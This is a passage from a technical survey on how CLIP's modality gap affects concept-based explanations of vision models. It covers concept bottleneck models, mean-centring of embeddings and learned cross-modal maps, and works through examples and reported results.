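The image term in the formula acts as an extra, unnamed feature. Its weight for a class is the sum of that class's concept weights. Suppose a gull classifier has weights of 20 on "webbed feet" and 10 on "grey wings", and two photographs show the same feet and wings equally clearly. If the image term is 0.03 higher in the second photograph, the gull score rises by 30 × 0.03 = 0.9. An explanation that multiplies each concept score by its weight would attribute 0.6 of this rise to the feet and 0.3 to the wings.

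Centring the texts would remove the image term but probably change accuracy little. If a class's weights sum to zero, raw and centred texts give the same class score. The two kinds of classifier therefore differ in only one direction, however many concepts there are, and the final layer can usually learn a nearly equivalent solution.

The normalisation determines which terms remain. The table includes CHOQOLATE (Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel, 2026), which rescales each concept's scores to run from 0 to 1 over the training images and then combines correlated concepts.

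| Method | Treatment of the scores | What still affects the comparison of classes |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc model | Division by squared text length; intercept per class | Image term |
| Label-free model | Standardisation per concept; intercept per class | Image term, divided by each concept's spread |
| LaBo | Positive, normalised weights; no intercept | Concept terms |
| CHOQOLATE | Lowest score set to 0 and highest to 1, per concept | Image term, divided by each concept's range |

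The entry for LaBo follows Yang and colleagues' description, in which the softmax runs over the concepts. Each class's weights then sum to 1, so the constant and the image term add the same amount to every class's score, while the concept terms favour some classes over others. Their printed formula instead normalises over the classes, so the total weight differs between classes and all the terms can affect the prediction.

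### Scores read without the final layer

A list of an image's top concepts uses the scores without an intercept to correct them, as does a rule that counts a concept as present when its cosine exceeds a threshold. A concept with a high concept term can therefore appear on the list for every photograph.

One of the filters in Label-free CBM shows how such a threshold can remove the wrong concepts. To remove concepts that don't occur in a dataset, Oikarinen and colleagues averaged each concept's five highest cosines and deleted the concept if the average fell below a cut-off. For CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include dogs, deer and horses, the cut-off of 0.25 removed "legs", "long legs" and "passengers". The concept term may have contributed, because it shifts all of a concept's cosines up or down. Image quality also matters. Oikarinen and colleagues noticed that CLIP gives low cosines to CIFAR's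 small, blurry pictures, so they chose higher cut-offs for other datasets. Accuracy was almost the same with the filter (86.3%) as without it (86.4%), so it did not reveal the mistake.

LaBo's method of choosing concepts has a related problem. It averages each concept's raw cosine over the images in each class, divides each average by the sum across all classes, and favors concepts with most of the total in a few classes. Suppose one concept averages 0.20 in one class and 0.15 in another, while a second averages 0.30 and 0.25. Both separate the classes by 0.05, but the shares are 57% and 43% for the first concept and 55% and 45% for the second, so the method would favor the first because its cosines are lower overall. This effect follows from the formula, but Yang and colleagues did not measure how often it changes which concepts are selected.

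Standardised scores avoid these comparisons between unequal baselines, but in a label-free model a score of zero means the average over the training images. When an explanation lists "NOT a rosy breast", the score for a rosy breast was below average, which isn't the same as evidence that the bird lacks one. Oikarinen and colleagues corrected one prediction by changing the score for "a hat" from 2.70 to 0, which set the score to the training average but did not remove the hat from the representation.

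### Accurate classifiers with meaningless concepts

A bottleneck can give high accuracy even if its concept names are arbitrary. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) replaced the concepts of a linear bottleneck with random strings of letters in one classifier and with terms from Roman law in another. Both classifiers exceeded 85% accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet.

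This is because two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one. If the matrix *C* computes the concept scores and *W* the class scores, the model's output is *WCx*, which is a linear classifier on the original embedding. The scores restrict this classifier only if *C* discards information that the classifier needs.

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a bound for random scores. Let *C* have *k* rows of random numbers from a bell curve, let the embedding have *d* dimensions, and let *v* be the weights of a linear classifier trained on the full embedding. The average squared error in reproducing that classifier's output from the random scores is at most

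λ (1 − *k*/*d*) ‖*v*‖² for *k* < *d*, and 0 for *k* ≥ *d*

Here λ is the variance of the embeddings along the direction in which they vary most. The bound is half its starting value when there are half as many random scores as dimensions, and the copy is exact when the two numbers are equal.

Srivastava and colleagues cite the modality gap as a reason CLIP's concept scores contain unintended information and random concepts reach high accuracy. But their own theorem shows that the gap isn't necessary for random concepts to reach high accuracy. The theorem doesn't involve text embeddings, so random axes would work just as well if image and text embeddings overlapped perfectly.

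The bound also suggests that random concepts should fail when there are few of them. *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023) reports this pattern on CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. In its experiment, 512 random words or short phrases matched the accuracy of 512 attributes written by GPT-3, but accuracy with random words dropped sharply when there were only 64. Accuracy with a short list is therefore better evidence that the names matter, though it still doesn't show that each name is right.

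Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, repeated the comparison on CIFAR-100 with random directions instead of random words. As they added directions, accuracy approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck. Models with named concepts from several sources did only marginally better than models with the same number of random directions. Schmalwasser and colleagues also trained a linear decoder to recover the original features from the random scores, and its error fell as the number of scores grew. They argue that recovery may need fewer scores than there are dimensions, because a network's features tend to occupy only a small region of the full space. If the features lie in an *m*-dimensional subspace, *m* random scores are almost always enough to recover them exactly.

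Zero-shot classifiers have a similar problem for a different reason. Some researchers add descriptions written by a language model to each class name. *Waffling around for Performance* (2023) gave every class the same random selection of these descriptions, and accuracy averaged 58.2%, compared with 58.6% for the matching descriptions. These classifiers have no trained layer that could recover the embedding, but every text still contains the class name. According to *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026), accuracy collapses when the class names are removed and only the descriptions remain. Using images from the target dataset to choose the attributes restores it.

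### Concept accuracy on synthetic images

Because class accuracy is a poor measure of concept accuracy, Schmalwasser and colleagues measured the concepts directly. They used Elements, a collection of synthetic pictures in which the shape, colour and texture of every object are known. The task was to classify pictures of single objects, such as a red striped square, into 36 classes.

They compared two final layers. One was trained on the concept scores in the usual way, so it could use any pattern in them. The other, called the oracle, applied the correct rule for turning true concepts into classes, so it could succeed only if each score measured the concept it was named after.

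| Source of the concept labels | Accuracy on the training labels | Accuracy on the true concepts | Trained classifier | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of picture | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, abstract patterns | 98% | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels, 25% flipped at random | 75% | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 79% | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 (with a text encoder) | 85% | 58% | 100% | 78% |
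| Grounding DINO (object detector) | 74% | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained classifier was almost perfect in every row, even the one where the oracle did little better than guessing. The first and third rows show that the underlying network, which Schmalwasser and colleagues had trained on related pictures, contained the information needed to recognise the concepts. The errors in the CLIP row therefore come from CLIP's labels or from how the model used them.

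The 56% figure is hard to interpret, however. If the 36 classes are all the combinations of one shape, one colour and one texture, at least 70% of the concepts are absent from any picture, so a model that always answered "absent" would beat CLIP's 56%. But the oracle classified 54% of the pictures correctly, about 20 times the rate of guessing, which would be surprising if the concept scores carried almost no information. The two results differ more for DINOv3, at 58% on concepts and 78% for the oracle.

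A misplaced threshold would explain this pattern. The scores may often rank the right colour highest but still mark some wrong colours as present. The label-free training loss ignores the mean and scale of CLIP's cosines, so it doesn't indicate where the threshold should be. A measure without a threshold, such as how often a picture with a concept scores higher for that concept than a picture without it, would separate ranking errors from threshold errors.

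Grounding DINO had the opposite problem and rarely detected the concepts. Its concept accuracy was still 85% because most concepts are absent, but the oracle had almost no detected concepts to use.

### Random and systematic label errors

Random mistakes did much less damage than CLIP's mistakes, even though a quarter of the labels were wrong. Schmalwasser and colleagues explain the difference with a condition on the errors. Let *c̃* be the label that CLIP or another tool gives to an image, *c** the true label and *f* the network's features. Training on the wrong labels still leads to the right solution if the average of

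(*c̃* − *c**) *f*

over the images is zero for every feature. The errors may be large, but they must be unrelated to anything the network represents. If a tool reports a boat whenever it sees water, its errors follow the water features, and the "boat" score learns to respond to water.

Random flips do not quite satisfy this condition. Flipping a quarter of the labels changes the average label from 1 to 0.75 for images with the concept and from 0 to 0.25 for images without it, so the average error still depends on the concept. But images with the concept still have a higher average label, so the trained scores can separate the two groups.

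The modality gap adds a concept term and an image term to CLIP's cosines. The concept term is constant for each concept, so standardisation removes it. The image term is a systematic error because it is a linear function of the image embedding, and it is added to every concept's score. A network that represents similar content will learn to reproduce this error.

Schmalwasser and colleagues measured the correlation between label errors and individual features. On Elements, the average was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. They conclude that Grounding DINO is preferable by this criterion. But in the oracle results DINOv3 was best and Grounding DINO worst, so small differences in the average correlation are a poor guide to choosing labels. The errors were also systematic on real bird photographs, judged against human annotations, so unusual synthetic pictures are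 not the only cause.

### Scores for parts that are not in the picture

Photographs offer a harder test than synthetic shapes, because parts of an object usually appear together. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, asked whether CLIP's score for a part depends on whether the part is visible. They chose a class and a part associated with it, such as a fox and its tail, and compared three groups of images: the class with the part visible, the same class without the part, and a different class without the part. The scores appear to be cosines multiplied by 100.

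| Dataset | Same class, part visible | Same class, part absent | Other class, part absent | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI (monuments) | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| CUB (birds) | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |

A failure means the group without the part had a higher average score than the group with it. A score unrelated to the part would fail half the time, so CLIP did no better than chance on birds and only somewhat better on the other two datasets. On ImageNet, images without the part scored 0.17 lower on average than images with it, and images that also showed a different class scored another 4.36 lower, so the score for "tail" mostly indicated whether the animal was of a kind that has a tail.

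Kazmierczak and colleagues call this concept hallucination. In CHOQOLATE's examples of cats, dogs and cars, the scores for "hair", "muzzle" and "tail" likewise rise and fall together, and "tail" scores highly for pictures that show only a cat's face.

These results help to interpret an earlier user study, in which Oikarinen and colleagues showed people the ten ImageNet pictures with the highest score for each concept. In 76% of the ratings, people agreed that the concept's name matched the pictures. However, the pictures with the highest score for "tail" would probably show tails even if the score responded only to the kind of animal. Pictures of the same animals with their tails out of view would be a stronger test.

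### How much of this comes from the gap

Each comparison uses a single text, so the concept term is the same for every group of images and cannot explain the failures with missing parts. Only the image term and the signal can differ between the groups.

The image term could matter for single photographs. Assuming the typical lengths of CLIP embeddings on COCO and a text mean unrelated to image content, it would vary by about 0.02 from image to image, more than ten times the 0.0017 difference between ImageNet pictures with and without a part. But averaging over a group cancels most of this variation, unless photographs without the part are systematically closer to the average text embedding. This might be true of close-ups, but nobody seems to have checked.

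Kazmierczak and colleagues mention the modality gap as a cause, citing Schrodi and colleagues' argument that captions contain less information than images. If captions of foxes rarely mention whether the tail is visible, training gives the encoders little reason to represent that fact separately from "fox". Subtracting a mean would not help, because this problem is not a constant offset between image and text embeddings.

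Wrong concept scores could have at least three other causes. The first is class association, as in the missing parts. The second is correlated label errors between things that often occur together, such as boats and water. The third is domain shift, in which a concept looks different in the images used to define it and the images to be classified. Schmalwasser and colleagues demonstrated domain shift without using text. In the second row of their table, the concept axes came from correctly labelled images of abstract patterns, and the oracle's accuracy fell to 21%. They also trained a classifier to tell the two sets of images apart. The more easily it did so, the more the concept axes' errors grew on the new images (correlation above 0.9).

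Each cause predicts a different result in experiments that change one thing at a time.

| Possible cause | Expected pattern | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Image term | Errors on all concepts share one component | Centre the texts and compare the explanations again |
| Class association | The score follows the class when the part is hidden | Remove the part from the same photograph |
| Correlated label errors | The score for one thing follows another | Vary boats and water independently |
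| Domain shift | Errors grow with visual distance | Test the same concepts in photographs and drawings |

The most useful comparison would score the same CLIP embeddings on two axes for the same concept, one derived from the concept's name and the other from labelled images. If the image axis separates foxes with visible tails from foxes without them and the text axis does not, the embedding contains information that the text axis fails to capture. Centring the texts would show how much of that difference comes from the constant offset. If neither axis separates the foxes, the embedding probably does not hold the information in a form that a linear score can use. Schmalwasser and colleagues made a similar comparison on Elements, but they used features from a small network trained on similar pictures, so their result does not show what CLIP's embeddings contain.

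On current evidence, the constant offset clearly affects raw thresholds and top-concept lists. It is not needed to explain why random concepts work, and it at most partly explains the scores of missing parts.

### Repairs and their own errors

An object detector can replace CLIP's cosines with labels tied to specific parts of the image. Srivastava and colleagues build their model, VLG-CBM, using Grounding DINO, which draws boxes around whatever a text describes. They label a concept as present if the detector draws a box for it with enough confidence, drop concepts that never get a box, and train the concept scores on the resulting yes-or-no labels. They also train on crops of the boxes, so that the label for a beak is paired with an image of the beak.

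Random concepts give high accuracy only in large numbers, so Srivastava and colleagues limit how many concepts the final layer can effectively use when they compare models. With a limit of five, VLG-CBM was between 4 and 51 percentage points more accurate than earlier methods on five datasets. The limit rules out one way of reaching high accuracy with meaningless concept scores. But the test still measures the accuracy of class predictions, and a concept detector's mistakes can help to predict classes too.

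Object detectors don't compare CLIP image embeddings with text embeddings, so the offset between the two doesn't affect them. They fail in other ways. Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute the failures on Elements to the difference between natural photographs and geometric shapes on white backgrounds. Tapli and colleagues add that bounding boxes cannot capture context or abstract relations. It is reasonable to drop "loud music", a concept GPT-3 supplied for a label-free model, because it has no visible location, but dropping "crowded" or "at night" would remove concepts that a viewer can see.

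Tapli and colleagues instead change the concept layer by putting a small non-linear network between the image features and the concept scores, so the two stages no longer reduce to a single linear classifier. The network still learns to reproduce CLIP's scores, so any image term or class association in them carries over. A non-linear layer also does not necessarily lose information. The recovery argument by Schmalwasser and colleagues covers random scores passed through a reversible non-linear function, and a final layer flexible enough to undo that function could still recover the features.

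Other methods penalise leakage, the information about the class that a concept's score carries beyond the concept itself. In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) measured how much more a predicted score reveals about the class than the concept's reference label does, and added the difference to the training loss. In their preliminary study of news articles with pictures, poorly predicted concepts leaked more. However, each reference label is the sum of CLIP's similarity between the picture and the concept and a text model's similarity between the article and the concept. A model that reproduced these labels exactly, including CLIP's errors, would therefore count as having perfect concepts and no leakage. Schmalwasser and colleagues detected leakage on Elements even in a bottleneck with 100% concept accuracy, so accurate concepts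 do not prevent it.

Kazmierczak and colleagues try to remove the context from CLIP's scores. Their method, CHILI, starts from the split of the embedding into contributions from attention heads and image patches. It filters out patches with unusually large values, which tend to store information about the whole image, and weights the heads to distinguish between contributions from the object itself and contributions that only suggest it. Keeping the object part gave better concept outlines and detection in misleading settings than competing methods, but slightly reduced classification accuracy. CHILI's formulas use uncentred text embeddings, so the method could be combined with the text-mean correction that Gandelsman and colleagues apply to their heatmaps.

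## What subtracting the mean corrects, and what it leaves

Centering would be a cheap addition to the tools that omit it, so the question is how much it achieves. As algebra, it removes the constant, the concept term and the image term exactly. The claim that it removes the modality gap's bias from an explanation is broader, and rests on four assumptions:

- The gap is one constant vector, the same for every image and its caption.
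- The mean of the reference set suits the images and words in the explanation.
- The mean contains no content that a reader would want named.
- Rescaling the centred embeddings to length one does no harm.

None of these holds exactly.

### How constant the gap is

Two papers offer theoretical support for a constant gap. *Connect, Collapse, Corrupt* (2024) proves that contrastive training leaves a fixed difference between an image's embedding and its caption's, plus random noise. The fixed difference is perpendicular to all variation in content. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) derives a similar perpendicular gap for encoders whose embeddings start out in tight clusters. If these results fully described real encoders, subtracting each modality's mean would leave only noise between an image's embedding and its caption's.

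Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Geometry of Compromise* that centring cut the distance between CLIP's image and text means by 97%, from 0.686 to 0.020. The average cosine distance between paired image and text embeddings stayed at 0.685, but it could not have changed, because they compute it on centred embeddings both before and after. A distance of 0.685 means a cosine of about 0.32, close to the 0.29 that Liang and colleagues' figures imply for COCO. If each centred embedding is a shared part plus independent noise, the shared part makes up only about 30% of its squared length, and noise makes up the rest.

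Averaging over many examples cancels independent noise but not a systematic mismatch, so it can show whether the difference left after subtracting the mean is noise. Schrodi and colleagues did this on MIT-States, a set of photographs labelled with an object and an adjective. For each adjective, they averaged the text embeddings of its combinations with different objects, then subtracted the average text embedding to get a direction. They did the same for objects, and built matching directions from the images. The matching text and image directions had an average cosine of 0.39 in CLIP and 0.46 in SigLIP, and 0.38 and 0.44 on photographs of shoes. If the gap were constant apart from independent noise, these values should have been much closer to 1.

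In a second version, they kept the average text and added the offset to it. The cosine for CLIP on MIT-States rose to 0.86, but object recognition accuracy went from 46.9% to 46.8%. Much of the rise in cosine probably comes from the average image, which both vectors then contain. The earlier, lower cosine is therefore a better guide to how well a centred word matches its visual counterpart.

Part of the mismatch is in a few coordinates that vary widely in one modality and hardly at all in the other. Schrodi and colleagues found that these coordinates also account for most of the offset. Suppose images vary widely along such a coordinate and texts do not. After centering, the coordinate adds almost nothing to the inner product of an image and a word, but it still adds to the length of the centered image embedding. This lowers the image's cosine with every word, and no weighted sum of words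 can reproduce the image's value on that coordinate.

Deleting such coordinates is not a good remedy. When Schrodi and colleagues set them to zero, starting with those whose means differed most, the gap gradually closed, but performance fell sharply, then only partly recovered.

An experiment with audio gives a rough idea of how much the mean accounts for. In *COMET*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied CLAP, a counterpart of CLIP for audio and text. They trained a captioning model on text embeddings and then gave it audio embeddings. The table shows its SPIDEr scores, which measure agreement with human captions.

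| Treatment of the embeddings | SPIDEr |
|---|---|
| None | 17.6 |
| Subtract the offset from the audio | 20.7 |
| Centre, and keep the 100 directions in which paired audio and text vary together most | 24.0 |
| Also describe both modalities by their coordinates on those paired directions | 27.5 |
| Train the captioner on audio embeddings instead | 26.8 |

Correcting the mean gave about a third of the total improvement. The last gain came from treating each audio direction and its text partner as the same axis, although the two do not point exactly the same way, a difference that no subtraction can correct. The proportions may be different for images, and captioning has different requirements from explanation, but the pattern is consistent with the low cosines Schrodi and colleagues found.

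### Explanations relative to a reference set

In the earlier example with axes for gap, dog and grass, the image mean was (0.8, 0.3, 0.3) and the text mean was (−0.8, 0.3, 0.3). A photograph of a dog on grass would have an embedding of about (0.8, 0.42, 0.42). Subtracting the image mean gives (0, 0.12, 0.12). Subtracting the text mean from the word embeddings gives (0, 0.3, −0.3) for "dog" and (0, −0.3, 0.3) for "grass". Both have an inner product of zero with the centred photograph, so SpLiCE would return an empty list even though both words in the dictionary describe the picture.

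After centering, "dog" stands for more dog and less grass than the average text, and this photograph is balanced between the two. If we add a fourth axis for cars, the word "car" to the dictionary and a photograph of a car to the reference set, the cosine of the dog-on-grass photograph with "dog" and with "grass" becomes 0.46, even though that photograph is unchanged and contains no car. With λ = 0.2, each of these two words gets a weight of 0.53.

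A dictionary of 15,000 words will rarely produce an empty list, but subtracting the mean can still reduce the weight of anything common in the reference set.

This happens because the mean encodes content as well as modality. If it encoded only "this is an image", it would be the same for every collection of images. In Dhimoïla and colleagues' measurements of the base CLIP model, the distance between the image and text means ranged from 0.72 on LAION to 0.86 on ImageNet, so at least one of the two means depends on the collection. The few words that Bhalla and colleagues found for the COCO mean do not rule this out.

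A mismatch between the reference set and the images has a predictable effect. Let *r* be the mean of the reference images and *m* the mean of the images that the user wants to explain. Then

*x* − *r* = (*x* − *m*) + (*m* − *r*)

The second part is the same for every image and adds (*m* − *r*) · *y′* to the score of each centred word *y′*. For satellite photographs centred on the COCO mean, this term would probably favour "aerial" every time. That correctly describes the kind of picture, but a user who wants to know how one satellite photograph differs from another would do better to subtract the mean of satellite photographs, which removes the term. An explanation is therefore hard to interpret unless it states its reference set.

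The size of the reference set matters less than its content. With the COCO figures, a mean estimated from *n* random photographs is typically off by a distance of 0.73/√*n*, or 0.07 for 100 photographs and 0.01 for 5,000. Zhu and colleagues found that the mean audio embeddings of one dataset's training and test sets were 0.028 apart, compared with 0.488 between the audio and text means.

None of the studies discussed here measures how word lists, component labels or concept scores change with the reference set, the prompt template or the type of image. The closest evidence comes from retrieval and classification. Zhu and colleagues took the means and the 100 directions from one audio dataset and used them to search another. The right clip came first for 27.6% of text queries, compared with 29.0% when the means and directions came from the dataset being searched. The drop is small, and some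 of it may come from the directions rather than the means.

Sato and colleagues found larger differences when they centered CLIP embeddings for zero-shot classification. With templates suited to each dataset, such as "a satellite photo of a forest", centering changed accuracy by between −4.2 points (on flowers) and +4.1 points (on EuroSAT's satellite photographs). With the generic template "a photo of a", the gain on EuroSAT was 15.3 points. The mean satellite image may be closer to some of the generic class texts than to others, which would give those classes an advantage that centering removes. If accuracy is this sensitive to wording, lists of words may be too. This would be easy to test by explaining the same photographs with several reference sets and templates and counting the words that stay on the list.

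### Rescaling near the mean

After centering, the example's photograph of a dog has length 0.42 and its photograph of a dog on grass has length 0.17. Rescaling them to length one multiplies the first and any noise in it by 2.4, and the second and any noise in it by 5.9. Suppose noise adds 0.08 to the second photograph's dog coordinate. That photograph's cosine with "dog" rises from 0 to 0.24, which is above λ, so the explanation now lists "dog" and omits "grass". Adding 0.08 to the first photograph's grass coordinate only lowers that photograph's cosine with "dog" from 1 to 0.99.

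Rescaling the image has the same effect on which words the lasso chooses as multiplying λ by the length of the remainder. To enter the list first, a word needs an inner product above 0.085 for the photograph of a dog, but only above 0.034 for the dog on grass. Words can therefore enter the explanation of an image close to the mean on weaker evidence, and the weights in the two explanations are on different scales.

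For CLIP on COCO, this has a limit because the image mean has a length of about 0.69 and every embedding has a length of one, so no photograph can be closer than 0.31 to the mean. Rescaling multiplies a typical remainder by 1.4 and the shortest possible one by 3.2. A specialised reference set raises both factors. If its images had an average cosine similarity of 0.8 with each other, the factors would be 2.2 and 9.5. Using a specialised set to bring out fine differences therefore also amplifies noise.

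Words close to the dictionary's mean have the same problem, and rescaling can also reorder the words because each is scaled by its own factor. A tool could report the length of an image's remainder so that users know when to distrust the explanation. It could also leave the centred image at its original length, as *SCoCCA* does.

### A smaller gap with lower accuracy

A correction can narrow the gap and still make classification less accurate. Sato and colleagues shifted each modality by a fraction α of the offset between the two means, varying α from −0.5, which widens the gap, to 0.5, which makes the means coincide. The gap shrank steadily as α rose. Average accuracy over ten datasets improved at first, then fell to 15.1 points below its original level at α = 0.5. In the worst settings, 33,804 predictions went from right to wrong, and on average five classes per dataset received 67% of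 them.

The problem persisted when Sato and colleagues used a larger CLIP model, which lost 10.5 points. It also persisted on CIFAR-100 when they replaced the short class descriptions with several written by a language model.

Centering after the shift made accuracy almost independent of α, because subtracting the means cancels any constant shift. The average variation in accuracy over the range of α fell from 18.5 points without centering to 0.2 with it, and no centered dataset varied by more than 0.7 points. The remaining variation comes from rescaling between the two steps. The loss of accuracy therefore comes specifically from moving both means to a shared point away from the origin, and is not evidence against centering.

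These results measure accuracy, which depends only on whether the right class came first, and Sato and colleagues limit their claims to zero-shot classification. The faithfulness of an explanation can change independently of accuracy. A correction could reorder every word below the first without changing any predictions. It could also remove a preference for common classes that helped on one dataset, which would lower accuracy while making the description more specific to the image. Centering lowered accuracy on flowers by 4.2 points, but this is weak evidence about whether centered explanations of flowers are worse.

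The bias that reduced accuracy also affects explanations, because the shift changes the score of any text, whether a class name or a dictionary word. A tool that closed the gap this way would be biased towards the same words for every photograph.

### Learning the correspondence from data

Since a constant shift cannot correct differences in direction or spread, some methods learn a map. One option is to retrain the encoders, as Liu and colleagues did with a loss that compares texts with texts and images with images, as well as texts with images. This reduced the gap by 82% at their stronger setting. A captioning score rose from 0.210 to 0.330. But retraining produces a different model, so an explanation of its embeddings may not apply to the original.

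Other methods leave CLIP unchanged. *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues, 2023) maps another vision model's features into CLIP's space. *SCoCCA* learns paired directions from images and captions. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes EZPC, which projects images and class names onto the same learned concepts.

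| Method | Data needed | Mean subtraction in its formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Text-to-Concept | Images | None |
| *SCoCCA* | Image–text pairs, plus labelled images to name the directions | Both modalities |
| EZPC | Images, class names and a list of concepts | None |

In *Text-to-Concept*, Moayeri and colleagues run ImageNet photographs through CLIP and another vision model. They fit a matrix *W* and a vector *b* so that *W f* + *b* predicts CLIP's image embedding from the other model's features *f* with the least squared error. They then compare the mapped features with CLIP's text embeddings by cosine similarity.

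This map, like the one used to label components of other vision models, leaves the modality gap in place. When the vector *b* is free, the errors of a least-squares fit average to zero over the training images. The mapped features then have exactly the same mean as CLIP's image embeddings, so the constant and concept terms reappear at full size. The signal tends to shrink because the map loses any variation that the other model's features do not predict, so the bias can be larger relative to the signal than in CLIP itself.

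In later work, *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* combines such a map with centering. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) reuses the map, but its formula compares the mapped features directly with text embeddings.

The map carries meaningful information. On photographs with labelled attributes, Moayeri and colleagues' scores ranked an image with the attribute above one without it about 80% of the time. This test ranks photographs for one word at a time, so the concept term cannot affect it. Correlations that the map had learned would also improve the result. As with the bottleneck labels, a model that detected only water could still predict part of CLIP's boat direction, and the explanation would then name boats.

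*SCoCCA* whitens the centred embeddings, rescaling them so that each modality varies equally in all directions, and then finds paired directions. It converts the image directions back to the original scale to form the dictionary.

*SCoCCA* names the directions by comparing each one with the average image of each labelled class, then assigning the class names one to one to maximize the total similarity.

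The paper compares the method with SpLiCE on 500 ImageNet classes.

| Measure | *SCoCCA* | SpLiCE |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between original and rebuilt embedding | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Zero-shot accuracy of rebuilt embeddings (CLIP: 75%) | 74% | 48% |
| Fall in a class's probability after removing its concept | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Share of squared weight on the ten largest concepts | 30% | 89% |

*SCoCCA* is far better at reconstruction and at removing a class, but its explanations are much longer. Accuracy was highest with about half of the concepts active. The removal test also suits the method, because the names come from average images of the classes the test is meant to remove.

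The one-to-one assignment gives every direction a class name, even when none fits. The correlations can also be accidental. Random-matrix theory predicts that two unrelated sets of 768 measurements will have a strongest canonical correlation of about 0.53 with 10,000 examples and about 0.17 with 100,000. Testing the directions on held-out pairs would guard against this. Zhu and colleagues object instead that whitening discards how strongly each direction varies and so hides which concepts matter most. Their own method therefore ranks directions by covariance. Both methods still subtract a mean, so their explanations remain relative to a reference set.

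**EZPC.** The concepts are vectors *a₁*, …, *aₘ*, which start out as the text embeddings of phrases such as "has feathers". For an image *x* and a class text *t*, the class score is

Σⱼ (*x · aⱼ*)(*t · aⱼ*)

Each term is one concept's contribution. One part of the training loss keeps the vectors close to their starting points. The other, multiplied by a weight λ, makes the resulting class probabilities match CLIP's. Neither part requires concept labels for the images.

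Splitting the concept vectors into their mean *ā* and remainders *a′ⱼ* shows how the text mean enters the score:

*m* (*x · ā*)(*t · ā*) + Σⱼ (*x · a′ⱼ*)(*t · a′ⱼ*)

The first part ranks the classes by their closeness to the average concept, in the same order for every image with a positive *x · ā*. This may be one reason Ozdemir and colleagues found low accuracy when the vectors stayed close to the text embeddings. On ImageNet-100, accuracy on the training classes was 37.7% at λ = 0.01, 69.9% at λ = 1 and 70.6% at λ = 100. They did not test whether centering the concepts at the start would have raised the 37.7% figure.

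At λ = 100, the explanations included concepts unrelated to the image, although accuracy was slightly higher than at λ = 1. The vectors were freer to move away from the phrases that named them. Ozdemir and colleagues call the explanations faithful by construction because the contributions add up to the class score, but a vector that has moved during training may no longer represent "has feathers". Checking this would require images in which feathers vary while the class stays the same.

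## Information that only one modality carries

Modality-specific information is content that varies between images or between texts and has no counterpart in the other modality. For example, image embeddings record whether bad cropping has cut off a photograph's subject, but captions rarely mention this. Centering subtracts the same vector from every image embedding, so it removes the average effect of bad cropping but keeps the differences between photographs.

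*UOT-Gap* (2026) notes that captions can also express abstractions with no visible counterpart. It therefore measures the gap by pairing image and text embeddings so that the total distance between pairs is as small as possible, while allowing some of each to stay unmatched.

An offset and modality-specific information can occur separately. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* analyses a toy training set of two images with the same caption. The caption contains less information than the images, but the loss is lowest when all three embeddings coincide, so unequal information does not by itself create an offset. Training on this set also erases the difference between the two images from their embeddings. Real encoders are trained on more varied captions and keep much of what any one caption leaves out.

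### What a list of words does with unnamed content

Suppose the centered embedding of a dog photograph has a component of 0.8 along a dog axis and 0.6 along an axis for bad cropping. The dictionary contains "dog", which lies on the dog axis, and "closeup", which is perpendicular to "dog" and has a cosine of 0.3 with the cropping axis. When the words are perpendicular, SpLiCE's lasso sets each word's weight to its cosine with the image minus λ, or to zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.2, "dog" gets a weight of 0.6. "Closeup" gets zero because its cosine with the image is only 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, so the explanation leaves out the cropping.

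If "closeup" had a cosine of 0.5 with the cropping axis, its cosine with the image would be 0.30 and its weight 0.10. The list would then include "closeup" even if the photograph were not a closeup, because the word would stand in for content that no word in the dictionary describes.

Image content that no word describes also lowers the weights of correct words. If the same photograph's embedding had no component along the cropping axis, its cosine with "dog" would be 1 after rescaling, and "dog" would get a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.6.

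Some words will match the cropping axis by chance. If SpLiCE's 15,000 entries pointed in random directions in 512 dimensions, the nearest one would have a cosine of about 0.18 with the axis. In this example, an entry with that cosine would not appear in the explanation at λ = 0.2, but it would if λ were below about 0.1.

*TEVI* (2026) uses a caption to choose which parts of an image embedding to keep, so that the edited embedding contains only what the caption describes. This is meant to improve the match between images and text, but an explanation of the original embedding should also cover what *TEVI* removes.

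### Atoms that are active for one modality

The encoder of a sparse autoencoder scores every learned vector, called an atom, and sets all but the highest scores to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining atom by its score and adds the results, and training reduces the squared distance between this sum and the original embedding. If the training data include both images and texts, researchers can check which atoms are active for images, for texts, or for both.

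Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained autoencoders on 600,000 COCO embeddings from each of CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2, which learns by predicting its input piece by piece. They call an atom's average activation its energy, and the share of it that comes from images its modality score. In all four models, most atoms scored close to 0 or 1, and these atoms had almost all the energy.

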